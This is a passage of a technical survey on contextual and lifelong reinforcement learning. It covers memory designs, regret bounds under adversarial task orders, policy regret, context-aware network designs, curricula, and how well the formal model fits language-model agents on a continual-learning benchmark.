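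*MATE* proposes a very simple memory of this kind. One network turns each transition x_i, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, into a list of numbers E(x_i). The memory after t steps is the sum

m_t = E(x_1) + E(x_2) + … + E(x_t).

A sum ignores the order of the transitions, which is appropriate because the context is constant and their order doesn't affect what they reveal about it. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the individual transitions, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In the earlier example where the room with the reward gives it only half the time, each step without a reward in the left room halves the odds that the reward is there, and so adds −ln 2 to the log odds. A single running sum then holds everything the robot knows about the context.

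The paper proves that a memory of 2nH + 1 numbers is enough to represent a continuous optimal policy, where n is the count of numbers that describe one transition. This guarantee is weak because the memory is about twice the size of the complete record of the task. If n is 40 and H is 200, the memory has 16,001 numbers, whereas the experiments used hidden layers of 128 or 256. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the right network.

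MATE's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. A Transformer, the type of network used in most language models, processes information from all the earlier steps of the task at each new step, so its total computation grows with H². MATE's grows with H, because each step only adds one term to the sum. A recurrent network, which updates its memory step by step, takes as little computation to run as MATE, but during training it has to process the steps one after another, while MATE can process them in parallel.

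The researchers compared MATE with a small Transformer and an LSTM, a common recurrent network. The three performed about equally well on four simulated walking and running problems with 200 steps each, where the hidden context was a target direction, a target speed or the robot's physical properties. MATE earned more reward than the others on a set of ten robot-arm tasks with 300 steps each. The robot-arm test used new object positions and goals but no new types of task, and each result came from only three training runs.

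In the third test, the agent had to remember a cue that told it which way to turn at a junction at the end of a corridor. An optimal agent earns 1.0 on average, and the best agent without memory earns 0.5. When the cue was at the start, MATE and the Transformer earned the maximum for every task length from 200 to 600 steps, while the LSTM got worse as the length increased. In a harder version, the agent first had to take a step away from the junction to find the cue. MATE still did well, the Transformer earned less than before, and the LSTM kept up with MATE until 400 steps but declined at 600. These figures are the better of two runs, so they don't show how reliably each design learns.

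Each agent in the corridor test trained on 80,000 tasks, and the scores don't include the reward it lost while learning. The scores are therefore a good guide for designers who can train a robot in a simulator, but not for designers whose agent has to learn the possible tasks after it is deployed.

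## What if the tasks are not drawn at random?

If tasks are drawn from a fixed distribution D, the probability of each task doesn't change with the season or with the agent's past behavior. Real tasks often violate this assumption. Brunskill and Li point out that different types of people use the internet at different times of day, and that an attacker could choose an agent's early tasks so that it does badly on later ones. An agent can also cause its own next task, as when the household robot breaks a glass and then has to clean up the mess.

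Learning theorists call an environment "oblivious" if the agent's behaviour does not affect it, as with the seasons, and "adaptive" if it responds to that behaviour, as the robot's user does.

Algorithms for general function classes, such as OPO-CMDP, need contexts to be drawn from a fixed distribution D because their oracle's error is small only on average over D. If contexts are not drawn this way, something else has to stay the same from task to task.

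### One house, many instructions

*Provably Efficient Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (Amani, Yang and Cheng, 2023, the published version of their 2022 paper) studies a setting in which an adversary watches the agent and chooses the context and starting state of every task. Only the rewards depend on the context. The agent sees the context, knows the reward function and gets one attempt at each task.

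Transitions and rewards must also be linear in known features:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and R_c(s, a) = ψ(s, a, c) · η.

Here φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers that describe a state and action, and ψ(s, a, c) is a list of d′ numbers that also describe the context. The agent has to learn the weights μ, which may differ from step to step. Amani and colleagues suggest that the context could be an instruction in ordinary language and that a pretrained neural network could supply the features.

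Their first algorithm, Lifelong-LSVI, makes a new plan for every task. It relabels all stored transitions with the rewards of the new task. Working backwards from the last step, it then fits a linear function that predicts the value of the next state from φ(s, a), and it chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a, c) = R_c(s, a) + θ(c) · φ(s, a) + β × bonus(s, a).

θ(c) contains the fitted weights, and the bonus is large where the agent has little data. If the features only mark which state and action the agent is in, the bonus after n tries is 1/√(n + 1), so 99 tries reduce it to 0.1.

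Whatever tasks the adversary chooses, regret is at most of order √((d³ + dd′)H⁴K), ignoring logarithms. Suppose the context in the two-room building can assign any reward between 0 and 1 to each of the six combinations of place and action. Then d is 6 and d′ is 36, and the bound becomes informative after about 10,800 tasks, if we also ignore constants. Merging the context into the state gives a smaller bound only when there are fewer than 360 contexts.

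The drawback is that Lifelong-LSVI may have to plan K times, using the data from all earlier tasks each time, so its total computation grows with K². A user who asks the robot for a glass of water has to wait while it processes all that data.

### Planning less often

UCBlvd, the second algorithm, replaces the separate plans with one policy for all contexts. It assumes that ψ combines φ with m features of the context, and that the designer knows a set of at most m representative tasks such that the context features of every other task are a weighted sum of those of the representative tasks. UCBlvd plans for the representative tasks as Lifelong-LSVI does. It then fits a single set of weights on ψ to all these plans as closely as possible, and may adjust each plan within its margin of error to make them fit together. For a new task, the agent only has to put the context into the resulting formula.

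The agent makes new plans only when it has learned enough since the last time. For each step of the task, it tracks the determinant of a matrix built from the stored features, which measures how much information they contain. It plans again once one of these determinants has grown by a factor of about 2.7. A determinant starts at 1 and can't exceed (1 + K/d)^d after K tasks, so this happens at most

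dH × log(1 + K/d)

times. With six features and five steps, that is 154 times in 1,000 tasks and 361 times in a million. The regret bound is the same as for Lifelong-LSVI, except for a factor that depends on how large the weights on the representative tasks can be.

An assumption called completeness makes this possible. For every value function that the algorithm might use, the expected value of the next state has to be linear in ψ(s, a, c). This is much stronger than assuming linear rewards. Suppose that the left room gives a reward of l per step, the right room gives r, and the context is the pair (l, r). The rewards are linear in l and r, but the best total from the hall is 5 × max(l, r), which has a kink where l equals r, so no fixed weights on l and r can produce it. A designer could add max(l, r) as a feature, but the assumption also covers value functions that the algorithm might consider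 while learning, and these have kinks elsewhere. Completeness holds if every context has its own feature, but then m is the number of contexts and the regret bound grows with it.

If completeness holds only approximately, the regret bound has an extra term that grows linearly with the number of tasks. In simulations on synthetic problems with d = m = 5, UCBlvd and Lifelong-LSVI earned almost the same reward per task, but UCBlvd planned only about 20 times, compared with 1,000 for Lifelong-LSVI. These problems suited the theory, so the result doesn't show how often completeness holds in a real house.

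### Is this a new kind of task?

When the context is hidden, an adversary can also exploit the order of the tasks. The two-phase method that Brunskill and Li published in 2013 explores its first tasks thoroughly and then assumes that it has encountered every context. An adversary could withhold one context until the second phase.

In 2015, Brunskill and Li reduced this difficulty to a game based on the coupon-collector problem, a classic puzzle about how long it takes to collect every type of coupon when each arrives at random. In their online version, the agent receives a coupon in each round without seeing its type. It can accept a loss to find out the type, or skip the coupon. Each coupon stands for a task. Finding out its type means exploring the whole task, and skipping it means treating the task as a kind the agent already knows.

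| | The agent already knows this kind of task | It doesn't yet know this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the task as known | ρ_0 (1) | ρ_3 (10) |
| Explores fully | ρ_1 (4) | ρ_2 (5) |

The agent sees its loss only if it explores. If it treats an unknown kind of task as known, it suffers the largest loss but doesn't see it, so it can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

An ideal agent would explore each kind of task once, when it first appears. With 10,000 tasks of four kinds, its total loss in the example would be 4 × 5 + 9,996 × 1 = 10,016. An agent that always explored would lose about 40,000, and one that never explored would lose 100,000.

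Brunskill and Li's algorithm, ForcedExp, explores task k with probability k^(−1/2). This probability is 10 per cent for the hundredth task and 1 per cent for the ten-thousandth, so the agent explores about 200 of the first 10,000 tasks. Since the probability never falls below 1/√K, the agent overlooks each kind of task at most √K times on average before discovering it. Expected regret against the ideal agent is therefore at most

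(|C|ρ_3 + 2ρ_1) × √K,

even if an adversary chooses the tasks. In the example, the expected total loss is at most about 14,800. Exploring less often would make the first term grow faster than √K, and exploring more often would do the same to the second.

In general, no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than √K, even when the tasks are random. The proof uses rare kinds of task that each have probability 1/√K. To find them all, the agent has to explore on the order of √K tasks. If it misses one kind, it will meet that kind about √K times and lose ρ_3 each time. The two-phase method's regret can grow only with log K, but the agent has to know the probability of the rarest kind in advance.

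Brunskill and Li note that starting the task and exploring only if something looks unfamiliar may help an agent in practice but not in the worst case. An agent that follows the policy for a familiar task may never visit the one place where the new task differs.

Applied to reinforcement learning, the result limits the number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than ε. Up to logarithms, the limit is of order

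K × |C|τ/Δ² + |C|H√K,

where τ is the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other, and Δ is the smallest difference between two contexts. The first term is the cost of recognising each task and the second is the cost of discovering new kinds. As in the 2013 paper, the average per task eventually doesn't depend directly on the number of states and actions, but the tasks have to be long enough for thorough exploration.

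Brunskill and Li tested ForcedExp and the two-phase method on 100 tasks in a 5-by-5 grid. A simulated adversary withheld one of four contexts until the two-phase method had finished exploring, then presented it 25 times in a row. In this context, a familiar policy gave a fairly good reward, but the opposite corner gave a higher one. ForcedExp eventually found that corner and collected more reward. The two-phase method found it only by chance.

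A second simulation used random tasks. A robot held a box for a person to paint, and the person belonged to one of four types, the rarest with a probability of 7 per cent. Over 80 tasks, ForcedExp earned an average reward of 18,801 per task and the two-phase method 18,543. After its exploration phase, however, the two-phase method earned 19,428 per task, compared with 19,012 for ForcedExp. At that rate, it would catch up in total reward after about 50 more tasks. ForcedExp was ahead because it used its knowledge sooner, but the two-phase method would do better over enough tasks if the task distribution stayed fixed.

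### Drift and forgetting

The algorithms above keep all the data they need from earlier tasks. When tasks change, neural networks that train only on recent experience have the added problem of forgetting what they learned before. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) models changes with a Markov process, in which the next context depends only on the current one. Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, allow a visible context to drift in any way, even within a task, as long as the agent doesn't influence it.

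One experiment illustrates forgetting with a 3-by-3 grid in which each step carries a penalty of 1. In one context, the shortest route to the exit goes through the centre and gives a total of −3. In the other, a trap in the centre carries a penalty of 10, so the best route avoids it and gives −5. An ordinary neural-network agent learned the short route, but forgot it soon after the trap appeared. When the trap disappeared 12,000 rounds of training later, the agent took about 2,000 rounds to recover, although it could see which context it was in. An agent with a separate table entry for each pair of state and context didn't forget, because learning about one pair left the others unchanged.

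Their method, LCPO, gives a neural network some of this protection. It stores a random sample of past situations and picks out those whose context differs clearly from the current one. Each time it improves the policy on recent experience, it limits how much the policy's choices in those situations can change. In the grid, the agent recovered almost immediately when the trap disappeared.

Hamadanian and colleagues also tested LCPO on five simulated control problems with changing wind, and on a computer system that has to deal with unusually slow requests. In the control problems, it did better than the other methods that learned online. For the computer system they used two real workloads and measured the delay of the slowest requests:

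| | LCPO, three settings | Best other online method | Trained in advance on all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload 1 | 1,048 to 1,076 | 1,701 | 984 |
| Workload 2 | 586 to 617 | 604 | 509 |

The improvement is large for the first workload but within the margin of error for the second. The scores also exclude an initial grace period in which the agent could explore without penalty, so they measure performance after the agent has had time to learn. The lifetime reward could be considerably lower.

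### Low regret and a poor life

The guarantee for UCBlvd covers a user who reacts to the robot's behaviour, including the user with the broken glass. But the regret in that guarantee compares the robot with the best policy on the tasks that actually arrived. If the robot's mistakes lead the user to give it easier tasks, the best policy is evaluated on those easier tasks too.

Suppose the robot can earn a reward of up to 5 per task for carrying drinks and up to 1 for sweeping. The user asks for drinks until the robot breaks a glass, and from then on only lets it sweep. Breaking the glass doesn't reduce the reward for the task in which it happens, unless the robot drops it before delivering the drink. Four robots each do 100 tasks. The first three deliver every drink the user asks for, and any that end up sweeping do so perfectly.

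| Robot | Lifetime reward | Best possible on its own tasks | Regret | Loss compared with the best life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, never breaks a glass | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, never breaks a glass | 400 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Delivers the first drink, then breaks the glass | 104 | 104 | 0 | 396 |
| Drops the first drink | 99 | 104 | 5 | 401 |

The robot that drops the first drink has a regret of 5 however long it lives, so its regret is sublinear. The slow robot earns four times as much, but its regret grows by 1 with every task. In the two-room building, ranking the robots by regret gave the same order as ranking them by lifetime reward, because they all faced the same tasks. Here the robots face different tasks, and the two rankings differ.

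An agent that maximises its reward on each task separately has no reason to prefer the first robot's behaviour to the third's. If carrying glasses safely earned 4.9 instead of 5, such an agent would learn to break the glass, gaining 0.1 once and losing 3.9 on every later task.

A similar dependence arises when software agents build on their own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems whose requirements grow over three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python files and later has to extend it to other programming languages. An agent that wrote every part of the program to handle only Python then has to rewrite much of it. The best model, GPT 5.5, met all the requirements at 14.8 per cent of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem. In 77 per cent of the runs, complexity became more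 concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Later stages may also be harder, so the agents' earlier code may not be the only cause of the low scores. Regret at each stage would be measured against the best programmer who inherited the same code, so the extra work caused by a bad early design would count as part of the task.

### Comparing whole lives

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an agent that has low ordinary regret but is merely "learning how to make its competitors look bad". They instead propose policy regret, which compares the agent's total with the total it would have received if it had behaved like the comparator from the start. The last column of the table above is the policy regret.

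The two kinds of regret can conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an agent with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The household where safe carrying earns 4.9 is a counterexample. A robot that always carries glasses safely there earns as much over its life as any fixed policy could, so its policy regret is 0, but its ordinary regret is 0.1 per task.

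Policy regret is also harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In the proof, the adversary picks an action that the agent might choose first and, if the agent chooses it, punishes the agent in every later round. Similarly, with the user who never forgives a broken glass, a robot that doesn't yet know that glass is fragile may permanently lose the better tasks before it can learn.

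If the adversary remembers only a limited number of the agent's latest actions, the agent can recover. In the method of Arora and colleagues, it repeats one action for a batch of rounds and learns only from the average result. For example, if the user forgives a broken glass after three careful tasks, a robot that stays careful for 100 tasks sees the normal consequences of that behaviour in at least 97 of them. In simple problems with one step per round, this method turns an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √K into one with policy regret of order K^(2/3). For a million rounds, √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000.

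Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, achieves policy regret of order √K in problems with many steps and hidden states, and proves that this rate is the best possible. The learner keeps one policy for a long period, but ends the period early if the data contradict the model behind the policy. The theorem assumes that the opponent has a limited memory and that a small change in the learner's policy changes the opponent's response only slightly. It also assumes that the opponent reacts to the learner's recent policies, not to individual accidents, so it doesn't directly cover a user who reacts to one broken glass.

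Designers can also treat a chain of linked tasks as one long task. Tennenholtz and colleagues do something similar within a session of a recommendation system, where each recommendation can change the user. Their comparator's recommendations change the user too, so it benefits from keeping people engaged. But their regret bound grows with H³√K. Joining ten tasks into one makes H ten times as large and K a tenth as large, which makes the bound about 316 times as large if nothing else changes. The agent also needs many chains to learn from, each with a fresh start, but a household robot may have only one chance to earn its user's trust.

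## Does seeing the context help trained agents in simulation?

Seeing the context can help a neural-network agent when the best action in a state depends on the context. How much it helps depends on how the context enters the network and on which contexts the agent trains in. Most of the evidence comes from simulated machines with adjustable physical properties, such as a cart that balances a pole. The agent trains on some pole lengths, and context-aware agents receive the length as an extra input. The experimenter then freezes the network and measures its average reward on other lengths, between the training values (interpolation) and beyond them (extrapolation).

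### An early benchmark

In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) built CARL, a library that adds adjustable contexts to 20 simulated problems. They score an agent by its "optimality gap", the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's reward, averaged over contexts. This is the regret per task of a policy that has stopped learning. Since the best possible reward is often unknown, they estimate it by training a specialist agent for each context.

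An experiment in CartPole, a pole-balancing problem, compared one context-blind agent trained on 64 pole lengths with 64 specialists, each trained on a single length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished about 40 per cent fewer episodes. The hidden context may not explain the whole gap, because each specialist also had a whole network for one pole length.

A more direct test compares the same kind of agent with and without access to the context. On a simulated walker with varying viscosity, the agent that saw the context learned faster and reached a higher score. On a pendulum of varying length, average reward did not differ meaningfully. In some of the 20 training runs on the pendulum, the agent never learned anything useful, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

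The results also depended on which properties varied. When pole length varied together with the time between control decisions, the context-aware agent coped better with long delays. When pole length and gravity varied together, the context-blind agent did much better, perhaps because the two effects cancel out. Neither agent reliably handled new combinations of familiar values.

In a test on Super Mario levels, both agents scored almost the same on the 16 training levels, but the context-aware agent did better on 16 new ones. Comparing the agents only on the training levels would not have shown this benefit.

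### Why appending the context can fail

Benjamins and colleagues simply appended the context to the state. Biedenkapp, in *Contextual Intelligence*, calls this common method "no silver bullet".

Seeing the context doesn't always help much. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a circular area whose position depends on the context. If all the possible areas overlap, a context-blind agent can go straight to the overlap and lose almost nothing, but if they don't overlap, it has to visit them one after another.

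A network also can't learn what an input means if the input never changes during training. A unit in the first layer computes

w_s · s + w_c × c + b,

where w_s, w_c and b are learned numbers. If c is always 1 during training, only the sum w_c + b affects the result, so training can't separate the two. If c is 0 in the test, the unit's value shifts by w_c for no good reason. With 100 such inputs, it shifts by the sum of 100 weights.

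Beukman and colleagues ran this test on CartPole. Only the pole length mattered, but they added irrelevant inputs that were 1 during training and 0 afterwards. Without these inputs, the agent with an appended context scored close to the maximum, but its score fell sharply as more were added. The test is rather severe, because a designer could delete an input that never varied in training. But the agent also did badly when the irrelevant inputs varied slightly around 1 in training and around 0 in the test.

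Showing an agent the context can make its learning algorithm harder to tune. In some of Benjamins and colleagues' problems, an automatic search found good settings more reliably when the agent did not see the context.

### Weights that depend on the context

Suppose an agent has to keep an object near 0, and its action a moves the object from x to x + c × a. If c is positive, a should have the opposite sign to x, and if c is negative, it should have the same sign. The best action therefore depends on x and c multiplicatively. When c is appended to the network's input as context, the first layer only adds the contributions of x and c, so later layers have to learn the interaction.

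A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. Here it could turn c into a weight w(c), so that the push is w(c) × x. Beukman and colleagues use one in their Decision Adapter, which inserts a small network A between two layers of the policy. If x is now the output of the earlier layer, the later layer receives

x + A(x; H(c)),

where the hypernetwork H computes all the weights of A from the context. The same H serves every context, so experience in one can improve behaviour in another.

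They tested the design on a problem like the one with the object, training at c = −5, −1, 1 and 5 and testing at 201 values from −10 to 10. The context-blind agent failed to generalise. Appending the context worked reasonably well, but the adapter earned more reward, and it did best outside the training range. All the networks had about the same number of learned weights, so size doesn't explain the difference.

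On CartPole, the adapter had a clear advantage only with the irrelevant inputs. It did better with 100 of them than the appended context did with 20. Results were similar for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, which was trained with three body masses and then tested with 200. But the adapter takes longer to train, and noise in the context lowered its performance enough that it did no better than appending the context.

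Other designs supply the context in different ways. Biedenkapp describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and feeds the context into that model. This agent generalised better outside the training range than agents with an appended context. An agent can also infer the context from recent experience, as MATE does.

### Training in a single context

Chapman and colleagues consider an agent that trains in only one context, c_0. An appended context is then constant, so the network can't learn what it means. They assume that the designer knows how the next state and the reward respond to a small change in the context, for example from the equations of a physical system. Each observed step then gives an estimate of what would have happened in a nearby context c:

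s′(c) ≈ s′ + (∂s′/∂c) × (c − c_0)

r(c) ≈ r + (∂R/∂c + ∂R/∂s′ × ∂s′/∂c) × (c − c_0).

The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces the true transitions and rewards in the usual Bellman equation with these linear estimates. In practice, the method changes each stored step into an estimated step in a randomly chosen nearby context, then trains the network on the estimated steps.

A one-dimensional version of one of their test problems shows how accurate this is. The next position is s + a + c, and the reward is the next position times c. If s = 0.5, a = 1 and c_0 = 0.2, the next position is 1.7 and the reward is 0.34. For c = 0.3, the estimated reward is 0.34 + (1.7 + 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.53, and the true reward is 0.54. For c = 0.5, the estimate is 0.91 and the true reward is 1. The error is nine times as large at c = 0.5 as at c = 0.3, although c = 0.5 is only three times as far from c_0.

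Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in a policy's value also grows at most with the square of the distance, if the problem is smooth enough. The theorem severely restricts the discount factor gamma, which must be below 0.5 if a change in the state carries over fully to the next state and changes the action by the same amount. In a small grid world with gamma = 0.9, the error near c_0 still grew with the square of the distance.

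The experiments compared the method with ordinary training in c_0 and with training in real nearby contexts. In one test, the context was the target speed for a simulated cheetah. For target speeds between 0 and 2, the method did about as well as training in real nearby contexts, and both stayed close to their score in the training context, while ordinary training got worse. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best. When the context was the direction Ant should run, the method matched training in real nearby contexts for most directions but fell behind for some. The estimates can thus replace much of the training in nearby contexts if the designer has the derivatives and the transitions are not random.

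### Choosing where to train

When the agent can train in many contexts, one network may struggle to learn all the tasks. Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, instead train separate policies in a few contexts and use the best of them for each task. They split the reward of a policy trained in context x and used in context y into four parts:

constant + quality of the policy + difficulty of task y − mismatch between x and y.

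If all policies have about the same quality and the mismatch grows like a distance, choosing training contexts becomes a clustering problem. The designer spreads the contexts so that every task is close to one of them. The algorithm checks both conditions as results come in and switches to a more general statistical model if they fail.

The scores in the table range from 0 to 1. The last two columns use 12 policies for the first two problems and 50 for the others.

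| Problem | Contexts | One context-aware policy | One policy per context | Random training contexts | Chosen training contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 900 | 0.997 | 0.935 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Two-legged walker | 512 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.805 | 0.826 |
| Traffic at a junction | 216 | 0.379 | 0.205 | 0.529 | 0.568 |
| Crop management | 216 | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The single policy did best only on CartPole. On the walker, most of the improvement came from having several policies, since even randomly chosen training contexts gave 0.805. Zhou and colleagues report a gain of 12.49 per cent over the best earlier method, but this is a percentage of the gap between random and ideal choice, so the gain in reward is much smaller.

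The specialists in the fourth column did worse than a few policies trained elsewhere. Picking the best of 12 policies probably protects against training runs that went badly. Low specialist scores can make the optimality gap misleading. If a specialist scores well below the best possible reward, the gap between it and a general agent understates how much the general agent is losing.

*Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first trains one policy on all contexts, then makes several copies and trains each on a different region. A curve fitted to each copy's progress predicts where further training will bring the most new contexts above a required score. On Ant with varying gravity and friction, the original policy met the requirement in 31.1 per cent of contexts, and more training on all of them did not help. Three specialised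 copies together reached 97.7 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent when the same training budget was split equally among them. Counting passes can exaggerate differences, since a policy that falls just short in every context scores zero.

### From easy contexts to hard ones

A curriculum changes the training contexts as the agent improves. The method of Sahraei Ardakani and Song draws contexts from a normal distribution. While the agent's average reward is below a set level, the mean moves in the direction of

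the average of V(c) × (c − mean),

where V(c) is the reward the agent expects in context c. For example, if gates of width 1, 2 and 3 give rewards of 0, 3 and 6, this average is (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2, so the mean moves towards wider gates. Once the agent does well enough, the distribution moves towards the target contexts. A limit on each change keeps the new tasks similar to the old ones.

| Problem | Context visible? | Success without a curriculum | Earlier self-paced method | New method |
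|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through a gate, narrow range of contexts | No | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Steering through a gate, wide range | Yes | 37.5% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Landing a spacecraft | No | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Catching a ball with a robot arm | No | 7% | 21% | 31% |

The agent in the second row could see the context but still failed most tests when trained without a curriculum. The standard error was 17 percentage points, which suggests that the agent learned the task in some training runs and hardly learned it in others. Seeing where the gate is doesn't help an agent that has never got through it. The spacecraft agent already succeeded in most landings without a curriculum, so adding one could not improve its results much.

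A curriculum also needs a sensible measure of how similar two tasks are. Wen and colleagues study mazes in which the context is the goal's position. Two squares on either side of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but the agent may need a long detour to get from one to the other. A method that moves the goal in a straight line towards its final position can therefore get stuck at the wall.

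The method trains a network to summarise each task by the states and rewards the agent encounters, and measures similarity between these summaries. In a simple maze, the practice goals then moved through the gap in the wall. Over five runs per maze, the method reached a return of 0.75 on the final task sooner than the alternatives. In mazes without keys or doors, a return of 0.75 means reaching the goal in half the permitted time. The part of the method that moves goals directly towards the target needs at least one success on the target task. Until then, the agent has to practise near the hardest goals it can already reach.

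### What the scores measure

In three of the problems that Zhou and colleagues studied, a policy lost reward roughly in proportion to the distance between the new context and its training context. Modi and colleagues assume this kind of regularity in their theorems. The maze experiments show that the obvious way to measure distance between contexts can be wrong.

The single policy's poor score on the walker suggests that training may not find the best fit, although the theorems assume a regression oracle that does. The comparison is indirect because these agents mostly learn policies by trial and error instead of fitting rewards and transitions.

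Almost all the scores measure a policy after training, so they estimate the random-task return, not the lifetime reward. Beukman and colleagues' main score, for example, is the average over an evenly spread range of contexts. The specialised Ant agent had one million steps of general training and up to four million of specialised training before its final test, and the reward from those steps wasn't counted. Choosing the best of several policies for each task also requires trying them all, which doesn't lower the score in a simulator but would lose reward for an agent that meets each task once. Wen and colleagues come closer to measuring sample complexity because they also count the practice steps on easier mazes, but they don't count the reward lost during practice.

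A fair test of lifetime reward would have to give every agent the same sequence of tasks, which would rule out using a curriculum to select them. Otherwise, an agent that practised on wide gates could collect more reward than one that started with narrow gates, without being any better at steering.

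## Does the model fit language-model agents that work through many tasks?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, then calls tools such as a web browser or a database until it has finished the job. Companies often give one agent a long series of related jobs, much like the sequence of tasks in a contextual MDP. Most parts of the formal model have a natural counterpart in such an agent. The context fits worst, because a request usually describes the job but not how the environment works.

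### The parts of the model

| Part of the model | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Context c | The request, and whatever else stays fixed during the job |
| State s | Files, databases and web pages, and the conversation so far |
| Action a | A tool call or a message |
| Transitions P_c | What the tools return and what they change |
| Reward R_c | Usually one score at the end, such as whether the tests pass |
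| Task distribution D | The mix of requests that users send |
| Horizon H | The limit on steps or tool calls |

Notes and network weights that last from one task to the next are part of the learning algorithm, not the tuple. The algorithm uses them to store what it has learned. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes web-browsing agents in a similar way. The agent gets a stream of tasks and chooses each action based on a written memory and what it has seen and done in the current task. At the end of each task, it gets a score between 0 and 1, and a language model then updates the memory.

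The model's notion of state fits language-model agents only roughly. An agent browsing the web sees a page but not the server behind it, so its state has to include the whole conversation. Conversations hardly ever repeat, so regret bounds that grow with the number of states are useless for these agents.

The context has a visible part x, the request, and a hidden part z, such as the layout of a company's database. Suppose the robot in the two-room building is told which object to fetch but not which room the objects are in. If the objects are always in the same room, it guesses only once and loses 1 on average over all its tasks. If somebody moves them at random before every task, it loses 1 per task, like the robot that guesses and corrects. If somebody moves them once without telling the robot, it loses 3 in total on average.

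If z is constant, it is an unknown part of the transitions and rewards, and algorithms for visible contexts can learn it. If z changes with every task, the agent has a latent context. An agent in an office is usually between these two cases, because the database stays the same for months and then changes overnight. Neither the guarantees for visible contexts nor those for latent contexts cover that situation.

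### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents discover and reuse this kind of hidden structure. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each of the benchmark's six sequences of jobs.

| Sequence | Jobs | What the agent can learn | Score per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Table layout and data formats | Share of the query budget left after a correct answer |
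| Bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the code is and how to test it | Share of the step budget left after a correct fix |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true channels |
| Survival in a fictional disease | 20 | Risk factors shared by five studies | Improvement on a naive forecast |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit |
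| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and effects of price | Accuracy of the forecast |

In the database sequence, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews. Column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent may run 15 queries per question, and a correct answer scores the fraction of queries left unused, so it earns 0.8 after three queries and 0.93 after one. After question 20 the database changes. Electronics, for example, gets a new column with updated prices, while the old column remains. An agent that relies on its earlier notes will then read the wrong prices.

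The sequences differ in how well they match a contextual MDP. In the bug-fixing sequence, the agent starts each bug with a fresh copy of the project, as the model requires. In the sales sequence, the agent's files carry over from year to year, so it can reuse its forecasting programs, and the starting state depends on its earlier work.

### Gain and regret

To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a reset before every job. The gain is

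G = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ r_k(with memory) − r_k(without memory) ].

Gain is closely related to regret, the shortfall from a comparator's reward. If V_k is the reward of any comparator on job k, then

G = Σ [ V_k − r_k(without memory) ] − Σ [ V_k − r_k(with memory) ].

Gain is thus the amount by which memory reduces regret. V_k cancels out, so gain can be computed without knowing the optimal policy, which is very useful for jobs like fixing bugs. But it also means that gain doesn't measure how far the agent still is from the optimum. In the survival sequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest reward of all the systems but the largest gain, because it did even worse without its notes.

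To compare sequences, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain per job by the difference between the maximum score and the system's score without memory. A normalised gain of 100 per cent would require the maximum score on every job. In the database sequence, the agent would have to answer every question without a query. Even an agent that knew all the tables could hardly do this, since it would still have to look up the figures. In poker, the maximum comes from a simulated expert who knows the opponents' strategies from the start. An agent that has to learn those strategies cannot expect to reach it, and the best score such an agent could achieve is unknown.

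### What the agents learned

The simplest memory, which keeps the whole conversation, including earlier jobs, in the model's input, did best. Asawa and colleagues compared it with a notepad that the model edits, with Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and with ACE, which updates a list of lessons after each job. They also tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which shorten long conversations automatically. The table shows seven of the twelve systems. Reward is relative to GPT-5.4 without memory, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

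| Model and memory | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole conversation | 22.3% ± 4.1 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 19.0% ± 7.1 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5% ± 5.7 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4, whole conversation | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
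| GPT-5.4, ACE | 4.6% ± 2.7 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0% ± 3.3 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

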